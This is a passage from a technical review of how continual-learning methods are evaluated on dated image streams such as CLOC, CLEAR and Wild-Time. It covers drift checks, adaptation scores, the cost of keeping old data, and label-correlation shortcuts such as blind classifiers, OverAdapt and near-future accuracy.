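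Under the streaming protocol, replay's next-domain accuracy rose 2.5 points to 78.1%, above its in-domain accuracy of 77.3% under the split protocol. This doesn't show that the gap to the future had closed, because the streaming model trained on 3,300 images per bucket and the split model on 2,310, and the replay buffer grew by the same amount. The extra data would probably have improved accuracy on the current bucket too. If that gain had also been 2.5 points, in-domain accuracy would have been 79.8%, leaving a gap of 1.7 points.

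Lin and colleagues could not measure that in-domain accuracy because the streaming protocol leaves no unused images in the current bucket. However, their results with pretrained features support the same explanation. Extra labelled images mattered less when they trained only a linear classifier on features from a network pretrained on bucket 0. Replay then scored 91.7% in-domain and 90.9% next-domain under the split protocol. The extra data in the streaming protocol raised next-domain accuracy by only half a point, to 91.4%, which is still below the in-domain score. Someone could settle the question by training on all 3,300 images and testing on both the current bucket and the next with the separate test sets released in 2022.

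The streaming protocol makes better use of expensive labels, and its larger test sets give more precise estimates. However, it holds out no past data, so a model's accuracy on a bucket it has trained on may partly reflect memorised images. In the worked example, only the six entries above the diagonal would remain valid, so neither in-domain accuracy nor backward transfer could be calculated.

Lin and colleagues accept this loss because performance on outdated images may matter less in a real stream. That is reasonable for a service that only has to label new photographs, but it makes a poor result harder to explain. To adjust for harder periods, Iovine and colleagues use a ratio whose denominator is the accuracy of a model trained on the test period, which the streaming protocol no longer measures. Holding out even a small part of each bucket, as CLOC does with its random 1%, would restore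 that measurement.

### How far ahead to test

CLOC and CLEAR both test on the next images in the stream, but the time gaps differ greatly. At the average rate, the next album in CLOC arrives seconds after the last training image. CLEAR's ten labelled buckets run from April 2007 to April 2014 and last seven to eleven months each. Bucket 0, which spans more than three years, raises the average for all eleven buckets to close to a year. *Wild-Time*, by Yao and colleagues, uses three-year blocks as time steps for two tasks based on medical records. A method that keeps up on CLOC may therefore be adapting to photographs from the same afternoon, whereas CLEAR tests adaptation to slower changes.

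The most useful test data comes from the period when the model will be in use. A company that retrains its model every night needs to know its accuracy over the following day, while one that updates its model once a year needs the average over the following twelve months. Neither CLOC's online accuracy nor CLEAR's next-domain accuracy gives a result for a day, a week or a month ahead. Researchers could get one by grouping CLOC's held-out images by their distance in time from the saved model. On CLEAR, they could sort the next bucket's images by upload date and check whether accuracy declines within the bucket, though 3,300 images are too few for a very fine division.

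CLEAR's forward transfer averages accuracy across many distances into the future. In the worked example, average accuracy is 88.0% one period ahead, 85.5% two periods ahead and 82.0% three periods ahead. Forward transfer is 86.2%, which may not match the accuracy under any real update schedule. With CLEAR's ten buckets, the average distance is 3.7 buckets, or about two and a half years. Early models also count more because they are tested on more future periods. The first three models account for 24 of the 45 entries, although they have had the least training data. Reporting accuracy separately for each distance avoids much of this problem. Results at the longest distances still need caution, since only one pair of buckets is nine steps apart.

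### Slow recovery inside a running average

Online accuracy can hide a slow recovery almost completely. Suppose two models have each averaged 20% over 100,000 steps of CLOC when a sudden change cuts their accuracy from 20% to 10%. One returns to 20% after 1,000 steps, or about three weeks of photographs. The other is still at 10% after 5,000 steps, more than three months after the change. At that point, the first model is twice as accurate as the second, but their online accuracies are 19.9% and 19.5%.

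The timing of the change also matters. If it had come after 5,000 steps instead of 100,000, the slower model's online accuracy would have dropped to 15% after another 5,000 steps at 10%. The average also includes a model's poor predictions from the start of training, so it can keep rising long after the model has stopped improving.

A reader can partly undo the averaging if a paper shows the whole curve. If A(t) is the online accuracy at step t, accuracy between steps t₁ and t₂ is

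[t₂ · A(t₂) − t₁ · A(t₁)] / (t₂ − t₁)

For example, if a curve rises from 8% at step 100,000 to 9% at step 150,000, the model scored 11% in between.

Researchers running a new evaluation can track recent accuracy directly. A sliding window averages the last W steps and ignores everything before them. A fading average F(t) instead gives old results less and less weight:

F(t) = α · F(t−1) + (1 − α) · a(t)

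In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) give the memory of a fading average as 1/(1 − α) steps, so α = 0.999 corresponds to about 1,000 steps. The fading average is smoother than a window and needs no stored results, while a window can jump when a run of unusual results drops out of it. In *On Evaluating Stream Learning Algorithms*, Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013) found that detecting changes quickly and efficiently required one of these ways of forgetting old results. Fading averages and windows are both noisier than an average over all results. With Cai and colleagues' scoring, a window of 1,000 steps contains about 1,160 images, which gives a margin of error of about 2.3 points at 20% accuracy.

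Recent accuracy can still change only because the mix of data changes. Suppose a frozen model locates 30% of photographs from one region and 10% from another. If the first region's share of the stream rises from 50% to 70%, overall accuracy rises from 20% to 24%. Prati and de Faria recommend monitoring recall, the share of each class that the model labels correctly, because a change in class frequencies alone does not affect it. In their experiments on synthetic streams and four real datasets, detectors based on overall error raised extra false alarms when only the class frequencies changed, but a detector based on such per-class rates did not.

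This advice suits CLEAR better than CLOC, because every CLEAR bucket has 300 images per class. In CLOC, the images that Cai and colleagues score average fewer than three per region each month, so many regions would have none and their recall would be undefined. Scoring every image in each batch would help, although some predictions would then come from a slightly older model.

If the date of a change is known, evaluators can score recovery separately. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, define restoration time as the number of steps until performance returns to its average in a window before the change. Their formula checks one step at a time, which would not work on CLOC as Cai and colleagues score it, because most steps have a single scored image and one lucky guess would count as full recovery. It would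 be safer to compare performance over a window after the change with performance over the window before it.

CLEAR can't show recovery within a bucket because it tests each model only after training on the whole bucket. Haug and colleagues warn that such periodic tests can miss short-lived changes. Researchers can still report the score for the worst period along with the average, as Yao and colleagues do for most of *Wild-Time*. In the worked example, the model trained only on period 1 averages 84.7% over the three later periods but scores 82% on the last, and that last score matters more to anyone still using the model by then.

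## Checking that the data drift, and that the drift calls for adaptation

A model can score well on later photographs without adapting if they look like the ones it trained on. A dated stream therefore tests adaptation only if a model that stops training loses accuracy on later images. Even then, the later images may be harder for every model, and updating can't recover accuracy lost for that reason. If old training images never interfere with learning from new ones, a model that keeps everything will do as well as one that has learned what to discard.

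### Loss of accuracy in a frozen model

Cai and colleagues checked CLOC for drift by training one model only on photographs from 2010 and another on a random sample of the same size from the whole period. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out images month by month. The 2010 model was far less accurate outside 2010, while the model trained on the whole period showed no sharp peak in that year.

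The all-years model is a good control because if photographs from 2010 had been unusually easy to locate, both models would have peaked then. The two training sets were the same size, so the quantity of data can't explain the difference. Sampling noise can't explain it either, since each month has about 4,000 held-out images, which gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points at 20% accuracy.

Near-copies are a more serious problem, because a held-out photograph from July 2010 may have one in the stream. The 2010 model trained on all of that year's stream, but the all-years model trained on only a fraction of it, perhaps an eighth. The 2010 model was therefore several times as likely to have trained on the near-copy, which would raise its accuracy on 2010 photographs even without any drift. The shape of the accuracy curve can help distinguish drift from near-copies. Slow drift should make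 accuracy fall gradually on both sides of 2010, while near-copies should make it drop sharply at each end of the year.

Even a genuine drop could come from label shift alone. Suppose the 2010 model gives region y the probability p₂₀₁₀(y|x) for image x. A researcher can adjust this for the label frequencies of a later month t:

p_t(y|x) ∝ p₂₀₁₀(y|x) · P_t(y) / P₂₀₁₀(y)

If the adjustment restored most of the lost accuracy, the model would need updated counts of the photographs from each region, but little new knowledge of how places look. Cai and colleagues did not try it, so their test shows that a model from one year fits other years poorly, but not what the model would have to learn.

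On CLEAR, the accuracy matrix provides the same check. Lin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from a network pretrained on bucket 0. After training on the first labelled bucket, the classifier scored about 90% on that bucket and 82% on the tenth. With 990 test images per bucket, the margin of error on this difference is about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The drop is roughly 1.3 points a year. Between neighbouring buckets it averages only 0.9 points, less than the margin of error on either bucket's score, so a researcher who compared just two neighbouring buckets could easily miss the drift.

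How much drift a test finds also depends on the model. When Lin and colleagues used the same training method with a ResNet18 trained from scratch, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on the next bucket than on the current one, compared with 1.1 points for the linear classifier. The pretrained features seem to cut the drift by more than half. But the linear classifier also made far fewer errors on the current bucket, and relative to that starting point, the two models' error rates rose by similar amounts. The linear classifier's rose from 8.4% to 9.5%, an increase of 13%, and the ResNet18's rose from 24.5% to 27.3%, an increase of 11%.

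### Larger changes in Yearbook and FMoW-Time

*Wild-Time* includes two image datasets on which researchers have studied in more detail how models age. Yearbook has about 33,000 small greyscale portraits of students, and the model classifies each student as male or female. FMoW-Time has satellite images from 2002 to 2017, which the model sorts into 62 kinds of land use, such as airport or hospital.

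Yao and colleagues trained a model on portraits from before 1970. It scored 98.0% on held-out portraits from those years and 79.5% on later ones. On FMoW-Time, a model trained on images up to 2015 scored 58.1% on held-out images from the training years and 54.1% on images from 2016 and 2017.

Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially, and for each one they tried a range of cut-off dates and kept the date with the biggest fall. That is reasonable for a stress test, but 18.5 points is therefore not an estimate of how much accuracy a portrait classifier typically loses. Models also did better on Yearbook portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, so the number of years since training is a poor measure of how far the data have drifted.

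Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained 21 kinds of model on all Yearbook portraits up to a given year and repeated this for successive years, so their results do not depend on a single cut-off. Convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns in an image, reached about 92.8% on the latest training period but averaged only 79.0% on later ones. A small network with no built-in assumptions about image structure fell from 69.3% to 62.3%. Frozen encoders pretrained on other images, with only a linear classifier trained on top, lost 7.9 to 10.4 points.

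Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model most accurate within a period are the first to become less useful. Their maps of which pixels influence the prediction fit this conclusion. In a convolutional network trained on data up to 1970, the influence was concentrated around the eyes, whereas in the simpler network it was spread over the whole picture, including the background.

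The ranking is uncertain, partly because it depends on how the loss is measured. With two roughly balanced classes, guessing scores 50%. The simple network started only 19.3 points above that and kept 12.3 of them, or 64%, while the convolutional network kept 29.0 of its 42.8 points, or 68%. By that measure the convolutional network retained slightly more, and it was also more accurate on later portraits. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match the models for size, and that the smallest versions of several types lost less accuracy than the larger ones. Their experiments do show strong drift, since every model ended up close to guessing at the widest gaps between training and test years.

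### Separating drift from harder data

CLEAR's matrix provides some evidence that lower accuracy on later images is not due to their being blurrier, more varied or otherwise more difficult. The linear classifier averaged 91.6% on the bucket it had most recently trained on. It scored about 90% on the first bucket, so it averaged about 91.8% on the other nine. If the tenth bucket is typical of those nine, an updated model would beat the first-bucket model on it by nearly 10 points. Part of that gain may come from the updated classifier's training on earlier buckets rather than from the newer images, but the tenth bucket can hardly be much harder than the first.

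Iovine and colleagues turn this comparison into a set of scores. They start from their ratio g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ), an older model's accuracy as a fraction of a fresh one's, and cap it at 1. The *Temporal Adaptation Score* applies the same idea to the next n periods together:

TAS(t) = [A(t, t+1) + … + A(t, t+n)] / [A(t+1, t+1) + … + A(t+n, t+n)]

The *Stability Horizon* is the largest number of periods h for which g(t, t+h) is still at least a threshold δ. The *Drift Horizon* is the first period in which a running total of changes in the older model's accuracy exceeds a limit λ. The total starts at zero. Each period adds the absolute difference between the model's current and starting accuracy, minus a small allowance ε, and the total is reset to zero if it would become negative.

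Suppose a model scores 90% on its own period and 87%, 85% and 82% on the next three, where freshly trained models score 91%, 92% and 93%. Its Temporal Adaptation Score is 254/276, or 0.92. The ratios to the fresh models' scores are 0.96, 0.92 and 0.88, so with δ = 0.9 its Stability Horizon is two periods. With λ = 0.15 and ε = 0, the running total goes from 0.03 to 0.08 to 0.16, so the Drift Horizon is three periods. With ε = 0.01, the total reaches only 0.13 and the model never counts as having drifted.

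Iovine and colleagues illustrate the first score with Yearbook around 1970. One model's accuracy fell from about 99% on its own period to 77% on the following years, yet its Temporal Adaptation Score was close to 90%. They attribute the drop largely to harder data. If 77% is nine-tenths of what fresh models achieved, those models scored about 86%. So roughly 13 of the 22 lost points come from later portraits being harder for fresh models too, and the other 9 come from the older model being out of date. Those 9 points are still a substantial loss that updating could have recovered.

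Yao and colleagues had tested in another way whether the later images were harder. They trained on merged data from all years and tested on the same later images as before.

| Dataset | Earlier images | Later images, trained on earlier years | Later images, trained on all years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearbook | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| FMoW-Time | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |

On both datasets, training on all years recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the loss came from outdated training data rather than from later images being harder. The exact size of the recovery on Yearbook is uncertain, because the appendix that reports this test gives 82.0% for training on earlier years, while the main results list that figure under a different training method. It is also unclear from the description whether the merged training data included some test images. If it did, the later years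 would look easier than they are.

The two findings on Yearbook are compatible. Yao and colleagues averaged over more than four decades of portraits, and even their model trained on all years scored only 78.6% on its worst year. Some years do seem harder, although most are not. Yearbook also has only about 400 portraits per year, so a fresh model trained on a single year may do badly because it has few examples. If Iovine and colleagues kept *Wild-Time*'s usual split, each yearly accuracy in the denominator comes from about 40 test portraits. At 86% accuracy, the margin of error is 11 points, though averaging over several years reduces it.

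### Problems with the adaptation scores

Because the model does not train after time t, a Temporal Adaptation Score near 1 means that updating it would improve its accuracy little. On Yearbook, the seven methods that Iovine and colleagues compared had average scores between 96% and 98%, so updates could recover only 2% to 4% of a fresh model's accuracy in a typical year. The lowest scores for the same methods ranged from 61% to 89%, so a few periods needed much more adaptation than the average suggests.

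The results on FMoW-Time expose other difficulties:

| Method | Own period | Later years | Temporal Adaptation Score | Stability Horizon | Drift Horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoCo features with a streaming classifier | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |
| SI (protects parameters that mattered before) | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
| CORAL (aligns features across periods) | 30.9% | 24.8% | 74.2% | 4.9 years | 6.5 years |
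| Separate training on each year | 31.9% | 25.7% | 74.6% | 4.5 years | 6.7 years |
| A-GEM (uses stored examples to limit updates) | 16.2% | 6.9% | 42.9% | 1.7 years | 6.3 years |
| Fine-tuning (continues training on new data) | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 years | 6.4 years |

SI has the best Temporal Adaptation Score, although fine-tuning is more accurate both on its own period and on later years. The score uses each method's own fresh accuracy as the denominator, so a method that learns each period less well can still score higher. A classifier that gives every image the same label would score 100% if class frequencies stayed constant. Dividing every method's accuracy by the best accuracy any method achieved on the period would fix this.

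On FMoW-Time, a model can beat the freshly trained one, which Iovine and colleagues call an "oracle" and whose accuracy they treat as the most a model could achieve on that period. The fresh models in the table score at most 33% on their own periods, while Yao and colleagues' model, trained on all images up to 2015, scored 54% on images from 2016 and 2017. The two figures average over different years, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. An outdated model trained on plenty of data can evidently beat an up-to-date one trained on little. Because the ratio is capped at 1, a model that beats its fresh replacement gets the same ratio as one that only equals it, even though the difference matters when deciding whether to update.

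The Drift Horizon has the most problems. It compares the older model's accuracy with that model's own starting accuracy, not a fresh model's, so harder data can trigger it even when the older model is as good as any other. It also takes the absolute value of each change, so a rise in accuracy counts towards drift as much as a fall. Iovine and colleagues describe it as the point where a decline becomes statistically significant, but the formula does not include the number of images used to measure each accuracy.

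The reported values are also close to their maximum of 7, which the test records when the total never passes λ in the six years it covers. For fine-tuning, eight of the ten training years received a 7, so the average of 6.4 mostly reflects an arbitrary code for "no drift found". Any set of methods whose totals rarely passed λ would have produced similar values, though Iovine and colleagues interpret the similarity as a common limit of about six years.

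Even the failure to trigger it is odd, because the MoCo model loses 11.5 points on average between its own period and later years. A steady loss of that size would pass λ = 0.15 in the second year if ε were zero. A horizon of 6.1 years suggests that ε was large enough to cancel most of the loss. The stated settings include λ but not ε, so readers can't check this.

The Stability Horizon is easier to interpret, but four of fine-tuning's ten values equal the six-year maximum, so its average of 5.1 years is a lower bound. The formula also uses the last period above the threshold, even if the model fell below it earlier and then recovered. On data like Yearbook, where accuracy can rise again after a decade, the first drop below the threshold would be a safer guide to when a model needs updating.

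### Whether old photographs get in the way

Drift can make a frozen model worse without making old training data harmful. Lanzillota and colleagues tested whether old data were harmful by comparing joint training with a network that restarts from random parameters each period. They repeated the comparison with different numbers of updates.

| Updates per period | Restarting, average accuracy | Joint, average accuracy | Joint model's lead | Estimated cost of old data |
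| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 0.465 | 0.681 | 0.216 | −0.066 |
| 6,000 | 0.562 | 0.713 | 0.151 | −0.011 |
| 9,000 | 0.610 | 0.720 | 0.11 | −0.003 |
| 12,000 | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.10 | −0.0006 |

The two accuracy columns are averages over the whole of training. The last column subtracts the joint model's accuracy at the end of each period from the restarted model's. A positive value would mean that old images had left the joint model with a worse final result. At 12,000 updates the estimate was −0.0006, with an uncertainty of the same size, so it was indistinguishable from zero. (The two averages in that row differ by 0.091, slightly less than the lead of 0.10 that the paper reports.)

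The main text describes CLEAR as having ten classes, but the appendix says the experiment used the 100-class version and a network with 100 outputs, so the results are on CLEAR-100.

Lanzillota and colleagues divide the joint model's lead into two parts:

lead = −c + (d_restart − d_joint)

Here c is how much old data lowers final accuracy, and d is how far a model's average accuracy during a period falls below its final accuracy. At 3,000 updates, the joint model gained 0.066 from higher final accuracy and 0.227 − 0.079 = 0.148 from faster learning. The sum, 0.214, is close to the measured lead.

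The formula also shows when keeping old data would stop paying off. A head start matters less as each period gets longer, while a lower final accuracy costs the same at every length. If c is positive, the restarted model draws level after N* updates per period, where

N* = N · (d_restart − d_joint) / c

At 12,000 updates, the numerator is 12,000 × (0.148 − 0.054), or about 1,130. If old photographs had lowered final accuracy by a full percentage point, the formula gives about 113,000 updates per period for the restarted model to catch up. The actual number would have been higher, because the numerator was still growing. On CLEAR, the estimated loss of accuracy is about zero, so the formula gives no crossover.

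Keeping old data did hurt performance on the sequence of five unrelated datasets, which cover cars, aircraft, textures, food and pets. Lanzillota and colleagues gave all five the same 30 output labels, so one label could mean a car in the first period and an aircraft in the next. The joint model trailed by 0.040 on average. Lanzillota and colleagues estimate the loss in final accuracy at 0.017. If that estimate applies to the same runs, the remaining 0.023 of the gap came from slower learning.

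Lanzillota and colleagues made two altered versions of CIFAR-10 that help show what the cost estimate detects. In one, they rearranged the pixels differently for each period, and in the other, they gave some training images wrong labels. They also measured the error of a model from one period when tested on another. The reported values appear to be increases over the model's usual error, since the 0.007 for CLEAR is far too low to be a raw error rate.

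| Stream | Cost of old data | Error on other periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLEAR | −0.024 | 0.007 |
| Five unrelated datasets | 0.017 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, all pixels rearranged | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, half the labels wrong | 0.137 | 0.008 |

The two measures give opposite results in the last two rows, although Lanzillota and colleagues treat them as agreeing on which streams are unstable. Rearranging every pixel makes a model trained on one period almost useless in another, yet training on old data as well does no harm, because a network can learn several arrangements side by side. Wrong labels hardly affect transfer between periods, but they do real damage in joint training because they give the network contradictory answers. The harm from old data therefore reflects contradictory labels more than visual change. Near-zero harm on CLEAR is consistent with the 8-point drop that Lin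 and colleagues found, because laptops changed shape but a picture of an old one remained a correct example of a computer.

Keeping every past image does little harm to a learner's score on CLEAR, so a high score is not evidence that a method can recognise and discard outdated images. Lin and colleagues got better results on CLEAR by favouring recent images in a small buffer, but their result concerns which images to keep when there isn't room for all of them.

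The result has several limits. It concerns accuracy on the current period, whereas CLEAR's main score uses the next one, for which old images could be more or less useful. Lanzillota and colleagues used only one network, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. At all four training lengths, the restarted network was still improving at the end of every period they examined. The cost estimate rose towards zero as training got longer, and it might have become slightly positive with more training.

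Restarting also discards the network's parameters along with the old images, which makes it a weak baseline. A model that kept its parameters but trained only on current images would begin each period with much of the same head start. Lin and colleagues found on CLEAR that continuing from the previous model always beat starting again. The lead of 0.216 therefore can't be attributed to old photographs alone. The comparison of final accuracies is less affected, since the restarted network has had time to catch up.

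Keeping old images may do more harm on CLOC. Cai and colleagues compared replay buffers of different sizes and found that one holding the latest 4 million images sometimes gave better accuracy than one with room for all 39 million. Label shift could explain this, because training on old photographs gives the model outdated frequencies for each region. But a smaller buffer also repeats each stored image more often, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the images' age.

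Lanzillota and colleagues' theory gives some idea of when a limited memory should help. In a simplified model with quadratic losses, each period has its own best set of parameters. If these parameters stay within a fixed region, it is best to keep all past data. If they move steadily in one direction, only the current period is useful. If they wander at random, the best choice is a window covering some number of recent periods. In simulations of random wandering, the best window shrank as the model got more time to learn from current data. It was 173 periods when each lasted a single update, 17 when each lasted 10, and only one when each lasted 1,000.

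They did not try the window on photographs, but CLEAR would make this easy. A researcher could train models on the most recent one, two or five buckets, or on all available buckets, with the same number of updates and the same starting parameters, and test each model on the next bucket. If accuracy kept rising as the window grew, old images would still be helping with future ones. If accuracy peaked at two or three buckets, the stream would favor models that discard older images.

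## Ruling out shortcuts from repeated labels

Label correlation, the tendency of neighbouring images in a stream to share a label, can also let a model score well on a drifting stream for reasons unrelated to drift. People take several pictures in one place before moving on, so a model can do well on the next image just by favouring the most recent labels.

### A blind classifier on ten photographs

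Suppose five people take ten photographs, which reach a model in this order, and the model has to name the city:

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taken by | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Chloe | Dev | Dev | Emi | Emi |
| City | Paris | Paris | Paris | Rome | London | London | London | London | Tokyo | Tokyo |

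A blind classifier predicts from recent labels and never looks at the image. The simplest one repeats the last label. It has nothing to repeat for the first photograph, but it labels six of the other nine correctly, or 67%, and goes wrong only when the city changes. If the photographs came in random order, two neighbours would share a city with probability

(3·2 + 4·3 + 2·1) / (10·9) = 22%

The other 45 points come from the order alone.

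Five of the six correct guesses fall inside one person's album. Scoring album by album removes them, because the classifier then has to label a whole album before it receives any of that album's labels. It gets Ben's, Chloe's and Emi's photographs wrong, and gets Dev's right only because he happened to be in London just after Chloe. Its accuracy drops to two out of seven, or 29%.

### Blind classifiers on CLOC and CGLM

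In the paper that introduced CLOC, Cai and colleagues reported a blind classifier that predicts the most frequent label among the previous ten images. They chose ten because it gave the best online accuracy. The blind classifier scored far above the 0.14% expected by chance, and their trained model scored well above the blind classifier. They suggested that future models could use the repeated labels.

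They also limit the problem by scoring only the first album of each batch, because the model has not trained on any photograph from that album. But they treat an album as finished as soon as another user's photograph appears in the stream. CLOC averages eight or nine photographs a minute, so one person's photographs from an afternoon in Paris can be split into many albums a few images apart.

A rough calculation suggests that this happens often. With 1.157 images per album, about 13.6% of CLOC's images directly follow another image from the same album. In *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024) found that copying the last label gives the correct label for 12% of images, so albums could account for nearly all of these. But Hammoud and colleagues found that guessing the most frequent of the last ten labels is correct for 17%. The extra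 correct guesses must come from labels that return after a gap, and many of those remain when only the first album is scored.

Repeated labels also complicate one of Cai and colleagues' conclusions. Their model had higher accuracy online than networks with a similar amount of training on shuffled data had on held-out images. They took this as a sign that fast learning and retention partly conflict. But the networks trained on shuffled data had no recent labels to exploit, so label correlation may explain some of the difference.

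Later papers often score every image, which lets a model learn the label of one photograph in an album and reuse it on the next. Prabhu and colleagues, for instance, feed CLOC to the model one image at a time and test it on the next image. They describe the original protocol as more restricted.

Hammoud and colleagues measured how well a blind classifier, which sees past labels but not the images, scores when every image counts toward accuracy. On CGLM, repeating the last label scored 50%, while guessing uniformly among the 10,788 landmarks would score about 0.01%. A score of 50% means that consecutive images show the same landmark in runs that average two images. On CLOC, the best blind classifier used the last ten labels and scored 17%.

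They put the accuracy of random guessing on CLOC at 2%, about 14 times the rate for uniform guessing. Always guessing the most common region wouldn't explain the figure either, at least in the tuning data, where no region had more than 10,000 of the 2 million photographs, or 0.5%. The 2% may be the level at which the blind classifier's accuracy stopped falling as they tested it further into the future. If so, recent labels still carried some information that far ahead.

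### OverAdapt

A network that looks at images could still learn the same shortcut. To test whether it does, Hammoud and colleagues built OverAdapt, a method that makes the shortcut as easy as possible to learn. It starts with a network that other researchers pretrained on Instagram photographs, freezes every layer except the last, and trains that layer only on the newest images, with one update per batch.

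The mathematics of the last layer shows why this works. The layer turns an image's features h(x), the numbers that the frozen network computes from the image, into a score z for each label. After one ordinary gradient step on a batch of n images, the score of label y for a new image x′ changes by

Δz_y(x′) = (η/n) · Σᵢ [1(yᵢ = y) − p_y(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)·h(x′)

Here η is the learning rate, p_y(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to label y for training image xᵢ, and 1(yᵢ = y) is 1 if y was the correct label and 0 otherwise. The features of this kind of network are never negative, so the product h(xᵢ)·h(x′) is positive for practically any two images. If 30 of the latest 64 photographs show one cathedral, and the model had given it a low probability, the cathedral's score rises for nearly every new image, and most for images that resemble the 30. If the batch is instead a random sample of everything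 seen so far, it will contain hardly any pictures of that cathedral, so the cathedral's score will not rise in this way.

Hammoud and colleagues then changed one part of OverAdapt at a time. The table gives online accuracy, and retention as accuracy at the end of the stream on held-out images from the whole period:

| Training images | Trained part | Online, CGLM | Online, CLOC | Retention, CGLM | Retention, CLOC |
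| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest only | last layer (OverAdapt) | 82% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| Newest only | whole network | 78% | 24% | 7% | 1% |
| Random sample of the past | whole network | 34% | 14% | 42% | 18% |

The choice of training images affects the results far more than the choice of which layers to train. Training on the newest images more than doubles online accuracy on CGLM but nearly eliminates retention. The comparison between layers is less controlled because the versions that train the whole network started from one pretrained on a different dataset, ImageNet.

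OverAdapt scored 82% on CGLM, more than 30 points above ACM, the strongest earlier method Hammoud and colleagues tested there. ACM, Prabhu and colleagues' own method, stores the features and label of every image and labels a new image by a vote among the most similar stored ones. On CLOC, OverAdapt beat every method except ACM.

Hammoud and colleagues attribute OverAdapt's success to a flawed evaluation. That is largely fair, since a model that has forgotten nearly every landmark it trained on is not a good landmark classifier. But repeated labels can't explain its whole score, because the blind classifier reached only 50%. OverAdapt must also be using the images, probably to choose among the few landmarks that had just appeared. Photographs from one visit also share weather, light and camera, which makes that choice easier.

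### Near-future accuracy

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is to test a little further ahead. Near-future accuracy scores the model at step t on the image that comes S places after the next one:

a(t) = 1 if the model at step t labels image t + 1 + S correctly, and 0 otherwise

The score is the running average of a(t), and S = 0 gives ordinary online accuracy. In the ten-photograph example, a blind classifier that repeats the latest label gets 6 out of 9 right with S = 0, 3 out of 8 with S = 1, 1 out of 7 with S = 2 and none out of 6 with S = 3.

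S should be the smallest shift at which the blind classifier does no better than random guessing. A smaller shift would leave the shortcut in place, while a larger one would add unnecessary drift between training and testing. Hammoud and colleagues used this rule to choose shifts of 256 images for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. Both numbers are powers of two, so the researchers probably tried only a few widely spaced values, and the smallest shift that works for each dataset could be well below the one they chose.

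The new score reversed the ranking. Methods trained only on the newest images fell by about 70 points on CGLM, to roughly 10%, and by at least 20 points on CLOC, to at most 7%. Methods trained on random samples of past images scored about the same as before and were now clearly ahead.

Hammoud and colleagues compared five methods, all trained on random samples of the past. In their slow stream, which allows ten updates per batch on CGLM and five on CLOC, CosineFC had the highest near-future accuracy, at 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC. CosineFC modifies only the network's last layer, so that it compares the direction of feature vectors and ignores their length. Its inventors designed it for offline continual learning, yet it came first in a test of rapid adaptation. Its retention on CGLM was 77%.

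In the fast stream, with one update per batch, ACM did best on CGLM, with 29%, followed by a method that trains only the last layer, with 21%. On CLOC, plain replay and CosineFC did best, at about 13%, while ACM had the highest retention, at 27%.

Hammoud and colleagues conclude that retention and adaptation are closely linked. The fast stream on CLOC is an exception, because the method that retained most was not the most accurate on near-future images. They report a bigger exception in their appendix, with batches that were half the newest images and half random past ones. On CLOC, this mixture had clearly higher near-future accuracy than random sampling alone but retained only about half as much. On CGLM, the two had almost equal near-future accuracy, and the mixture again retained less.

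Prabhu and colleagues also tested ACM with these shifts. It beat other methods that use frozen features by 5 to 10 points. They offer this as evidence that its high online accuracy did not come from label correlation. The result shows that ACM works well without repeated labels, but to show that repeated labels did not raise its online accuracy, they would need to compare ACM's own scores with and without the shift.

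### What a score one day ahead measures

CLOC averages 12,000 to 13,000 photographs a day, so a shift of 16,384 images spans 29 to 33 hours. CGLM's shift of 256 images is a similar fraction of its stream, about 0.04%, so it would also span a day or two if that stream lasted about a decade.

Slow drift can hardly affect a score over 33 hours. On CLEAR, a classifier that stopped training lost about 1.3 points a year, or less than 0.01 points over that time. The mix of places in CLOC can change faster than the look of laptops, but a model trained on random samples of the past, with yesterday's photographs weighted no more than those from several years ago, still does well one day ahead. This suggests that near-future accuracy mostly measures how well the model locates photographs in general.

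The success of the half-and-half mixture on CLOC is the best evidence that near-future accuracy also rewards adaptation. Recent images evidently contain something that still helps more than a day later. This could be a real change in the stream, such as the start of the ski season, or just a tourist taking photographs in Rome for a week with the same camera. A blind classifier might miss the tourist's pattern among thousands of other photographs, but a network could match the tourist's new pictures to the old ones. Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge that they removed only correlations between labels, and that correlations between images are harder to isolate.

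*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* provides an independent check. It trains a small network on CLOC with replay, but the correct labels arrive late. A model whose labels are 100 batches late is always tested 100 batches beyond its newest training label, so its score amounts to near-future accuracy with a shift of that size. Each batch holds 128 images:

| Delay in images | Approximate time | Accuracy |
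| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 20.2% |
| 1,280 | 2 to 3 hours | 15.8% |
| 6,400 | half a day | 12.8% |
| 12,800 | one day | 11.7% |

The paper attributes the losses to a changing distribution. However, about half of the total loss comes in the first two or three hours, when places can hardly have changed, so that part is more likely due to runs of repeated labels ending. Accuracy fell another 1.1 points between half a day and a day, so recent data were still useful after half a day. These figures don't show where the decline ends.

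Hammoud and colleagues say it is unclear whether near-future accuracy definitively measures rapid adaptation. They also note that a fixed S may not suit the whole stream, because label correlation can change over time. The time covered by a fixed shift also varies, since 16,384 images take two days in a year with 3 million photographs but one day in a year with 6 million.

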